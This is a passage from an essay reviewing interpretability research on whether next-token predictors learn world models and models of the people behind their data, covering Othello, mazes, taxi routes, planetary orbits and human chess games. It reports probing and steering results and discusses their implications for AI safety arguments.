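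There are signs of this toward the end of games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate above, which counts only how often the most likely move is illegal, over whole games. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30, the network sometimes computes the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct full board. Few empty squares are left by then and more of them are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the network's internal board late in games still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the network still uses the board at that stage.

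The theory in the previous section suggests that a network trained to predict the next move would also represent squares that have no bearing on that move because those squares may matter later. In a transformer, the calculation for each move can draw on activations from earlier moves, so ordinary training also adjusts those earlier activations to help with later predictions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tests this with "myopic" training, which adjusts the activations at each move only to help predict the next one. The myopic Othello network represented the board much less well. But its training was also less stable and it predicted moves less accurately, so its weaker board representation may partly reflect worse learning in general.

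### Inferring which game produced the moves

Other networks also learn to represent the board. In 2025 researchers repeated the experiment with seven language models, and *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) cites this work as evidence that the finding holds across different architectures and ways of training. *MetaOthello* itself examines what happens when the data come from more than one game.

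They first needed a fair measure of how well a network predicts, because some games have more legal moves than others and are therefore harder to predict. Let *P* be the true distribution of the next move, *Q* the network's prediction, and *U* a uniform guess over all 65 options (the 64 squares and a pass). Their score is

α = 1 − D(*P* ‖ *Q*) / D(*P* ‖ *U*),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the loss above the entropy floor. A network at the floor scores 1, and one that guesses uniformly scores 0. The researchers can calculate *P* exactly because they wrote the program that generates the games.

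A network trained only on classic Othello scored 0.995. In a position with ten legal moves, a uniform guess over 65 options has a loss of log₂ 65, or 6.02 bits, and the lowest possible loss is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A score of 0.995 means that 0.5% of this 2.70-bit gap remains, or about 0.014 bits, so even a much larger network would have almost no predictable structure left to learn.

Chawla and colleagues then trained a network on 20 million classic games and 20 million games of a variant called NoMidFlip, without labeling which game was which. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the network has to predict the next move without being sure which game it is following.

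The ideal solution is to keep a probability for each game and update it after every move. If eight moves are legal in the classic game and ten in NoMidFlip, a random player makes each legal move with probability 1/8 in the classic game and 1/10 in NoMidFlip. A move that is legal in both therefore multiplies the odds of the classic game by 1.25. A move that is legal in only one identifies the game. Until then, the best prediction is an average of the two games' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

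The trained network does something close to this, scoring 0.991 on classic games and 0.983 on NoMidFlip. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe could estimate the probability of each game from the network's activations with about 90% accuracy. Probes on the first four layers did no better than one given only the raw list of moves. The network also shares most of its board representation between the games. Editing its representation of a NoMidFlip board with directions found for classic Othello worked nearly as well as using NoMidFlip's own directions.

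They traced how the network distinguishes the two games. Neurons in the fourth layer respond to squares whose contents would differ between the games, and an attention head in the fifth layer passes the result on. To test this circuit, the researchers took openings that fit both games and considered only next moves legal in just one of them. Without steering, the network put 48% of its probability for these moves on the ones legal in the classic game. Steering the circuit toward the classic game raised this to 68%, and steering it toward NoMidFlip reduced it to 1%. Steering a different attention head in the same layer had no effect.

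This is close to the simplest case of a network modeling its data source. The choice of rules is a hidden variable that the network infers from the moves, and changing the inferred value changes its predictions. If the hidden variable were a player's skill instead, the same kind of evidence would suggest that the network has a simple model of an agent.

A second variant, DelFlank, removes trapped discs from the board and allows a move next to any disc of the player's own color. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games to still be compatible with the classic rules at move ten. A network trained on both games therefore has little to gain from keeping both possibilities open, and it commits to one early. On the rare longer sequences that fit both games, a probe could read the classic board with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The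 probe had worked well on ordinary DelFlank games, so the network had learned to represent the DelFlank board, but it did so poorly on sequences where training almost never rewarded it.

Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games, in networks of one size. Real data sources vary in many ways at once. The experiment doesn't show how many hidden variables a network would track, or how rare a variable could be before the network failed to track it.

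### Games without players and games with them

The synthetic Othello games had no players to model. Planning wouldn't help predict their moves either, because whether a move is legal depends only on the current position. The theory therefore predicts that Othello-GPT will have neither an agent model nor a planner. If researchers looked for an agent model and found none, that would slightly support the theory, but it would be very weak evidence about what a network learns from human games.

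Unlike the random games, the championship games had players, and the network trained on them behaved differently. Li and colleagues measured how much each prediction depended on the network's representation of each square. For the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always just those that made the move legal. The championship network also relied on many others. This makes sense, because an expert chooses among legal moves by looking at the whole board. But associating certain kinds of position with good moves would have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the network represented the expert.

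The championship network also had a worse board model, with a lowest probe error of 9.4% against 1.7% for the other network. Nanda remarked on this in 2023, describing the championship network as the one trained to be good at Othello. Li and colleagues trained both networks on the same type of task, predicting moves, and the championship network learned from experts' moves without being rewarded for winning. The reader who had imagined a "win" button therefore went too far in taking the result as an example of an agent discarding whatever it doesn't need to win.

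The network trained on random games also saw almost 180 times as many games as the one trained on expert games. That alone might explain why the expert-trained network represented the board less accurately. Alternatively, experts may play so selectively that a network can predict their moves fairly well without tracking every square. Training a network on equally few random games would help separate these explanations.

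Other evidence confirms that the championship network modeled the board poorly. Cao and colleagues summarize a test by Vafa and colleagues, who found that the network could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Random play leads to many unusual positions, so a network can predict it well only by learning rules that work almost everywhere. Most possible positions never appear in a small set of expert games.

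This makes Othello a poor test of whether networks model the people behind their data. The larger dataset consisted of random games, so there were no people to model, and the network trained on human games had too few to learn even the board properly. Li and colleagues also probed that network only for the contents of squares, not for anything about the players. Chess allows a better test because it has many more human games and a known fact about each player to probe for.

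## Mazes, taxi routes and orbits: how much of the source is learned

Othello-GPT represents nearly the whole board, but it learned from random games, in which almost any square can soon affect which moves are legal. Researchers have run similar experiments on paths through mazes, taxi routes through Manhattan and the orbits of planets. Computer programs produced all three datasets, so there were no players to model. The networks predicted very well, but they varied greatly in how much of the maze, the city or the physics they represented.

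### Mazes

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to solve small mazes. A program generated the mazes on a grid of at most seven by seven cells. The mazes have no loops, so only one path joins any two cells. The network receives each maze as text that lists the open connections in random order, followed by the starting cell, the target cell and the path between them. Each connection names two neighboring cells and ends in a semicolon. Every cell has its own token, and the network has to learn which tokens stand for neighbors.

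The two networks the researchers studied most closely had about 19 million weights each and solved 96.6% and 94.3% of the mazes. They differ mainly in how they encode token order. The more accurate network learned a separate vector for each position in the text, while the other used rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart tokens are.

In both networks, attention heads in the first layer combine information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows them. The heads attend to the positions one and three tokens earlier, where the cells always are. In the more accurate network, the heads also divide up the grid like a chessboard. One head attends mainly to cells whose row and column numbers have an even sum, and two others attend mainly to the rest. Neighboring cells always fall into different groups, so together the heads pick up both ends of a connection.

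To see what the heads produce, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild a network's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Unlike a probe, which looks for something researchers chose in advance, an autoencoder finds its features without labels. The rotary network had a single feature for each connection. The other network used two, one specific to the connection and one active at semicolons in general.

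That difference may explain why Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) could not change a network's behavior by editing what their linear probes had found. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, they had used those probes to reconstruct entire mazes from the activations at a single token. Spies and colleagues think that editing along a probe's direction also disturbed the general semicolon feature.

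Interventions on the autoencoder's features did work. Switching on the feature for a passage that the maze didn't have often made the network take a path through the wall. Switching a feature on changed the path more reliably than switching one off, perhaps because the networks rely more on signs that a passage exists than on signs that it doesn't. However, only the rotary network allows a fair comparison. Every removal failed in the other network because the mazes with an extra connection to remove were longer than any in its training, and it couldn't solve them even before the intervention.

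This network fails when the text lists more connections than its training examples did. But when the researchers added a connection by switching on the feature that represents it, the network behaved correctly in 35% of cases. At least part of its trouble with larger mazes therefore comes from processing longer inputs rather than from using a map with more connections.

At a fork, the right turn depends on where each branch leads, so training must reward some way of working out routes. Spies and colleagues traced how the networks build the map, but not how they choose a path, so the results don't show whether the networks plan. Mazes are also an easy case in one respect, because the input lists every connection and the network only has to organize them. Learning a map that never appears in the input is harder, because the network has to piece it together over many training examples and store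 it in its weights.

### Taxi routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a map of Manhattan that has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives a starting point and a destination, then a compass direction for each street the taxi takes. The endpoints came from real taxi records, but programs generated the routes, so the data don't reflect drivers' habits. One training set used the shortest paths, a second used the shortest paths after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks.

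All three networks almost always predicted a legal next turn. On new pairs of endpoints, between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four with seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. Two positions can differ greatly and still allow the same moves for hundreds of turns.

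The researchers therefore looked at longer continuations. They counted the network as accepting a continuation if the network gave every turn a probability above 1%. Their first test, which they call compression, checks whether the network treats histories that lead to the same state as equivalent. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The score is the share of such pairs for which the researchers found no continuation that the network accepted after one route and rejected after the other.

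Their other test, distinction, checks whether the network tells different states apart. For two routes that lead to different states, they collect the shortest continuations that are legal after the first route but not after the second. The recall score is the share of these that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. A perfect map would score 1 on both tests.

They also added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination.

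| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Merging score | Separating score (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

Even replacing 1% of the turns reduced the valid routes of the network trained on shortest paths from 99% to 66%.

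Finally, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real street fitted a route. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors alone didn't seem to explain this, since adding them to correct routes at the same rate gave a much more accurate map. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

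### Inside the taxi network

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* that they had found a good map inside the random-walk network. They calculated a vector for each intersection from the network's average activations there. Matching the current activations to these averages gave the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections they tested.

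They then changed the taxi's position in the network's internal representation. In 200 scenes where the taxi was one turn from its destination, they subtracted the vector for its real intersection and added the vector for another intersection, also one turn from the destination but in a different direction. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of the scenes. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of the scenes when the edit used the vectors of random intersections.

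The network also represents streets. Linear probes of its activations during a ride predicted which intersection a given move would lead to, and they were right for 89% of legal moves at intersections they had not been trained on.

Another part of the network's activity acts as a compass pointing from the taxi to its destination. When the researchers set the compass to north, the taxi drove north. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The destination is part of the input, so the network can represent it without inferring anyone's intentions. Following the compass doesn't require planning either, since the network can favor legal turns in roughly the right direction without evaluating where they lead.

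The network had learned only from random walks, and its routes normally wander too. But the researchers found one direction in its activations that controls how directly the taxi heads for its destination. By changing the activations along that direction, they could produce routes ranging from extreme wandering to roughly shortest paths.

The network did badly on the earlier tests despite having a good map because its vectors for different intersections overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. It stores the vectors for more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions. The signal for the taxi's real position is usually strong enough to dominate, but if it weakens, the vector for a different intersection can become more active. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's real position. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because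 intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors.

The tests put the network in conditions where this signal is weak. Training rides typically started nine moves from the destination, while the rides used to draw the map typically started 32 moves away. Conditions are worst when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, which was the case in 0.1% of the situations in training but 5.4% of those in the test.

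The merging test was also misleading about where the network went wrong. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in a pair ending at the same intersection. The network's activations indicated the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, yet 94 pairs failed the test because the network made errors later, in the continuations. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

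As a further check, they added the correct position to the network's activations after every move. The share of test rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, but the share of detour rides that succeeded rose only from 63% to 72%, and the merging score only from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of position therefore accounts for much of the network's trouble, but a good part remains even when the correct position is supplied.

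The original conclusion is much better supported for the networks trained on shortest paths. Only 13% of intersections in one of these networks, and 17% in the other, passed the same 90% test. Probes for streets were right for 24% and 12% of moves. The earlier linear probe had located the taxi more than 90% of the time in these networks, perhaps because busy intersections dominate that average. Both networks did track compass directions, which helps explain how they could find their way on ordinary trips despite representing intersections and streets so poorly.

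This matters for any argument that a system is safe because it doesn't know something. A network can fail a test because it lacks a representation or because it doesn't use one properly in unusual conditions, and its outputs alone may not show which. Failures on questions about people would therefore be weak evidence that a medical network has no model of people. Researchers would have to look for such a model inside the network, and they could still miss it with the wrong probe.

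### Orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His description predicted the planets' positions very accurately but didn't explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits would also arrive at Newton's law.

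They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions (*R*² above 0.9999).

The researchers tested what the network had learned by seeing how it adapted to new tasks. In Newton's theory, the state consists of the bodies' masses and their relative positions and velocities, and it determines what happens next. A network that represented this state should quickly learn other quantities that depend on it. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each (trained it a little further). They then compared each copy's predictions for other orbits with those of a model given the true state. The network often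 treated similar states as different and different states as similar.

Next they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from a model with access to the true state.

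The difficulty of inferring a planet's mass can't fully explain the poor force predictions. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so no predictor could infer it from the positions. But when the researchers rescaled the forces along each orbit in our own solar system to remove the effect of the planet's mass, the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the results were nearly the same.

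Another weakness of the test is that a system can fail it by not applying a law that it could state if asked. In a version of the test, Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's full path and ten of the true forces, without telling them that the numbers were forces, and had them fill in the others. Most of their answers were poor too, although Newton's law had surely appeared many times in their training text.

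The researchers also found mixed results in Othello. After they fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. Still, earlier training on game records helped with new questions about the board. A transformer with this training reached 96% accuracy at reporting which color had more discs, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

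Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the way the network received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighboring intervals were no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the network had to learn which intervals were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the trained token vectors with an *R*² of 0.86, and errors of that size make it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

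Liu and colleagues then simplified the problem to one planet per system and the same sun every time, and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the inputs during training so that the network would learn to handle its own small errors. What the network represented depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probe read the force better than the ellipse, and the *R*² for the force rose to about 0.999.

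Two positions are enough here because of the form of Newton's law. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) − *GM* **r**(now)/|**r**(now)|³ × (Δ*t*)²,

where **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun and *M* is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. In Vafa and colleagues' data the sun's mass varied from system to system, so a network would have needed at least one more position to work it out.

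The networks that received more positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. When the networks received enough past positions, training them to predict favored Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues probed the networks but didn't intervene on them, so they didn't show that either kind of network uses these quantities to make its predictions.

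I think this is the strongest evidence against assuming that good prediction leads to a model of the deeper source. A network needs only the shape of an orbit to continue it, so it gains little by representing the cause. Similarly, a network might predict people's behavior from regularities in what they do, without representing the beliefs and goals behind it. Such a network could still do harm, because a crude model of how people respond may be enough to influence them in familiar situations, just as Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict the planets before anyone understood gravity.

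### What changes the result

The variety of the training routes seems to matter more than their quantity in explaining why the taxi networks differed so much. The random walks were the largest training set, with 4.7 billion tokens, while the shortest paths had only 120 million. But the paths with altered street lengths had 1.7 billion tokens, 14 times as many as the shortest paths, and Vafa and colleagues trained a network about 17 times as large on them. That network did no better on merging or detours than the one trained on shortest paths. Efficient routes skip many possible turns and never show a taxi recovering from a wrong one, while random walks include many odd turns and roundabout ways to the same place.

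The same contrast appeared between championship and random Othello games. Records of what skilled people do probably resemble the shortest paths, since competent people avoid most of the options open to them. Medical data from randomized trials are more varied, because the trials assign treatments by chance. A network trained on trial data might learn more about how the body responds to treatment than one trained only on doctors' usual choices.

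Changes to the training task have helped less, at least on the taxi tests. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, used shortest-path routes to train networks to predict up to eight tokens ahead, and tied these predictions to each network's own later activations. The merging score rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, and the share of routes that were valid with 1% random detours rose only from 69% to 73%.

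Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, instead trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues compared networks of the same size trained on random walks, this method raised the accuracy of the street probes from 82% to 95%. Success with detours hardly changed, at 78.5% compared with 77.5%, since a more accurate map doesn't help much if the network still loses track of its position.

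Designers can also build in some of the structure. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, trained small transformers to predict where a series of moves would lead in new mazes. The network receives only the starting map and the moves, so it must track the intermediate positions itself. A version with a two-dimensional memory laid out like the maze reached perfect accuracy on some of these tasks, while an ordinary transformer did not. This result is less relevant to the worry about unintended models, because the designer chose the form of the memory.

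Larger networks didn't do better on these problems. A random-walk network with vectors about a quarter as long as the original's made fewer illegal moves and handled detours better (78% compared with 63%), though its map was about as good. In experiments on a simpler repeating motion, Liu and colleagues found that lengthening the token vectors beyond about eight numbers did little to improve how well the network represented which positions were close together, but using fewer intervals helped a great deal.

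Longer training can matter, though. In one run that Beckmann and colleagues followed from start to finish, the network learned which moves were legal and which way the destination lay before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. Early on, it could navigate fairly well without a precise map. The map formed later, under the same training on the same data.

None of these experiments tests size on data from people, where the theory says it should matter most.

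## Chess transcripts: learning about the human players

Records of human chess games, unlike the mazes, taxi routes and orbits, can show whether a network models people. Lichess, a free chess website, publishes its games with each player's rating, a number that goes up with wins and down with losses. Ratings range from around 500 for beginners to around 3000 for the world's best players. A network that receives only the moves has to infer how strong the players are, and researchers can check the inference against the published ratings.

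### Karvonen's experiment

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million Lichess games, well over a hundred times as many as the Othello championship network had. One had 8 layers and 25 million weights, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. They received each game as text in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. Karvonen gave them neither the players' ratings nor the rules of chess.

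More than 99% of the networks' moves were legal. They weren't repeating memorized games, since each of 100 sample games had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. A linear probe on the larger network identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen also erased pieces that the network was about to move from its internal board. After the edit, 92% of its moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with 40.5% before it. Enough human games can therefore produce a good board model, which the Othello results had left uncertain.

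Karvonen then tested whether the network represented the players' skill. A probe that estimated White's rating between turns 25 and 35 was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 points on an untrained network. Most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor probe could come fairly close by guessing near the middle. Separating players below 1550 from players above 2050 was a clearer test. The probe did this with 90.5% accuracy on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one.

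To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players. The difference between the averages is a skill vector,

*v* = mean(strong) − mean(weak).

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations should make the network predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should lead to weaker ones. The networks played 5,000 games with and without these edits against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at its weakest level, which has a rating of roughly 1300. In another set of games, the networks started playing after 20 random moves. The table gives their win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

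| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding skill barely helped the larger network when it played from the standard position. Karvonen suggests that the network had little room to improve, because the average rating in its training games was 1690, already above its own ability. Adding skill helped a great deal after 20 random moves, probably because such a game looks like one between very weak players, so a good predictor continues it with weak moves. In support of this explanation, the skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill.

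The unfamiliar positions may also have made the board harder to track. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to report the exact board after every move. Their larger networks did this almost perfectly on new human games but still made errors on games of random legal moves. Similar tracking errors could help explain why adding skill didn't fully restore the win rate seen from the standard position.

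### How much of a player the network represents

Karvonen's result is direct evidence that a narrow-domain model can represent something about the people who produced its data and use it in its predictions. This representation is an agent model in the sense used here, but a very limited one. It could be just a running record of how good the moves have been. The 20 random moves shifted the skill estimate as a bad player's moves would have, even though no player chose them.

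Estimating skill doesn't require a complex program either. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses n-gram models, which count how often short sequences of moves occur, with a separate model for each of seven skill groups. The program adapts its predictions to the level a player has shown so far, without anything resembling a model of a mind.

Skill is also a single number about play in the current game. Karvonen probed for the board and for ratings, so the experiment provides no evidence that the networks represented anything about a player's life, a player's intentions toward the network, or the network itself. Even when the network plays Stockfish, it is predicting the next move in a transcript. It can do that without representing that one of the players is a machine, so the skill vector need not be an estimate of the network's own ability.

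The larger network did better on most measures. The skill probe was 90.5% accurate on it and 88.6% accurate on the smaller one, and adding the skill vector after random moves raised its win rate by 26.5 points instead of 15.6. This is weak evidence about scale, though, because the networks differ in size by only a factor of two, and with one training run of each, we can't tell how much of the two-point gap in probe accuracy is chance. The vector may have helped the larger network more because that network was better at chess, not because it had a richer estimate of the players. Karvonen also tested both networks for the same trait, so we can't tell whether a larger network begins to represent other things about people.

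### Networks that receive the rating

Researchers who want programs that play like people often supply the player's rating instead of leaving the network to infer it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks called Maia, each on 12 million games from a different rating band between 1100 and 1900. Each network was most accurate for players near its own band. The network for the strongest band predicted only 46% of the weakest players' moves, while the network for the weakest band predicted almost 51% of moves by players close to its level. Knowing a player's skill therefore improves accuracy by several percentage points, which helps explain why Karvonen's networks learned to infer it.

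To predict people's chess moves well, a network has to learn which mistakes players at each level make, because weak players don't simply play like strong players who look fewer moves ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead Stockfish could search, it became easier to beat but no better at predicting weak players. At every depth, it matched human moves only 33% to 41% of the time.

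A network that predicts a weak player's mistakes may still represent what the player overlooked. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Playing Dumb*, using *Maia-2* (2024), a network trained on 169 million games. Maia-2 takes both players' ratings as input and covers all skill levels. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a serious blunder at the lowest skill setting and the best move at higher ones. They probed the network for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the skill setting.

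Next they retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into moves. At the lowest settings, the network then chose the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%. This overstates how easily one could recover strong play, because they trained a separate final layer for each concept, on positions where that concept mattered, so the training supplied part of the answer by indicating what to pay attention to. On positions that depended on other concepts, these layers mostly did worse than the original. In another test, they amplified internal features related to the concept without retraining the network, which raised the share to 42.7%.

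As with the taxi network, poor performance doesn't necessarily mean that a network lacks the relevant representation. A network that predicts people may also perform badly because it predicts that the person would.

### Outplaying the people in the data

A network can also play better than everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million weights on Lichess games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, but only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a network choose its most probable move nearly every time.

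Suppose three equally common players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise each always makes the same mistake, one that the other two never make. A network that can't tell the players apart gives the best move a probability of 40% and each of the three mistakes 20%. If it samples from these probabilities, it plays the best move 40% of the time, like the players. If it always picks the most probable move, it plays the best move every time, because the players share that move but not their mistakes.

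Zhang, Zhu and their coauthors prove that if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a network that samples without lowering the temperature performs at the players' average, so it can't beat the best of them. The vote also needs players who make different mistakes. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play above that rating, and in common positions the moves in its training games varied less than those in the other two sets.

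In this example, a better model of the individual players would remove the advantage. A network that identified the player would give that player's usual mistake a probability of 60% and pick it. Because a network can outplay the people in its data by averaging over them, superior play is poor evidence that it models them individually. The researchers also caution that removing errors by averaging is not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond a human expert.

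*Transcendence* suggests that its networks represent the players' identities, based on a two-dimensional plot of the networks' activations. But the plot shows matching regions for positions where White is winning and where Black is winning. A network could produce that pattern by representing which side is ahead, without representing who is playing.

### Recognizing individual players

Chess moves carry a lot of information about who made them. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to map games by the same person to similar vectors. Given 100 games by an unknown player, the model picked the right person from thousands of candidates 98% of the time. The researchers warn that identifying people from their decisions threatens privacy.

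Players are much harder to recognize with less data. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), the researchers tried to identify one of 400 players by checking whose personal model best predicted the moves. They succeeded 98.3% of the time with 100 full games, but only 11% with ten games from which they had removed the first 15 moves by each side, which is still far above the 0.25% expected from guessing. The personal models also captured the kinds of blunders each player tended to make.

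Knowing which player is moving also helps predict the move. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) describes a network with a learned style vector for each of 47,864 players. The vectors raised its move-prediction accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. Some of that gain may come from information about the players' skill, which is hard to separate from style. *Matilda* (2026) criticizes earlier models of individual players for not separating the two, and introduces a style vector designed to be independent of rating.

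These networks had an advantage over Karvonen's because their training games were grouped by player. A network that reads one unlabeled transcript at a time would have to recognize the player from a single game. Picking out one player from 400 takes about 8.6 bits of evidence, and picking out one from a million takes about 20. Even ten games without their openings usually weren't enough to pick out one player from 400, so a single game will rarely identify anyone. The network could still benefit from recognizing broad types of players, such as those who like a certain opening or attack early, but Karvonen didn't test for this.

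### What else about the players could improve prediction

In chess, the current position (with a few details such as castling rights) determines which moves are legal. If earlier moves help to predict the next one, they must carry information about the player. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier positions do help, even when the network already has both players' ratings. Giving a network with five million weights the previous seven positions raised its accuracy at predicting the next move from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gains for weak players. The researchers think the history reveals something about the player.

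Past positions may reveal a player's passing state more than a lasting trait. Going from seven past positions to 31 brought no further improvement, although a longer record should be better evidence of a stable style. Recent moves might show what a player is trying to do, such as bringing a knight to a particular square. That would be close to inferring an intention, but a habit of following one kind of move with another would have the same effect. Researchers would need probes and interventions to tell these two explanations apart.

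Larger networks seem to improve mostly by learning more chess, rather than more about the players. Increasing the size from 5 million to 79 million weights raised accuracy from 55.4% to 57.1%, and the gain was several times greater for strong players than for weak ones. Monroe and colleagues argue that weak players' moves are easy to understand but inconsistent, which limits how well they can be predicted, while strong players' moves are more consistent but harder to work out. However, accuracy counts only the top prediction, so it could miss small improvements in the probabilities that come from knowing more about the player.

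A network can learn more about players when its training data includes more than their moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a network trained on records that included how long players thought about each move and when they resigned. Its predictions of thinking time had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual times. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in 0.1% of the others. Doubling Allie's size improved its accuracy at predicting moves by 0.3 percentage points, while halving its training data reduced accuracy by one percentage point.

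Time pressure probably shows in the moves too. The tests of Maia, Allie and *Chessformer* excluded moves by players with less than 30 seconds left because such moves can be nearly random. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which models individual players from few games, filters out moves made under extreme time pressure for a similar reason. A network could predict moves better by inferring that a player is running out of time, but studies that leave these moves out can't show whether it makes that inference.

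Secret help from a chess program should also be detectable, because Stockfish and people play so differently. But Lichess removes cheaters, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe its database as almost entirely genuine human games. Training on those games does little to reinforce a representation of cheating, because it is so rare in them.

Tiredness, or anger about an earlier loss, might make a player blunder more. But a network may be unable to tell tiredness from time pressure or a temporary lapse using a single transcript. If these causes all affect later moves in the same way, the network only needs a general estimate that the player is now playing badly to predict those moves. Records that linked a player's games over an evening and included clock times could make the distinction worth learning.

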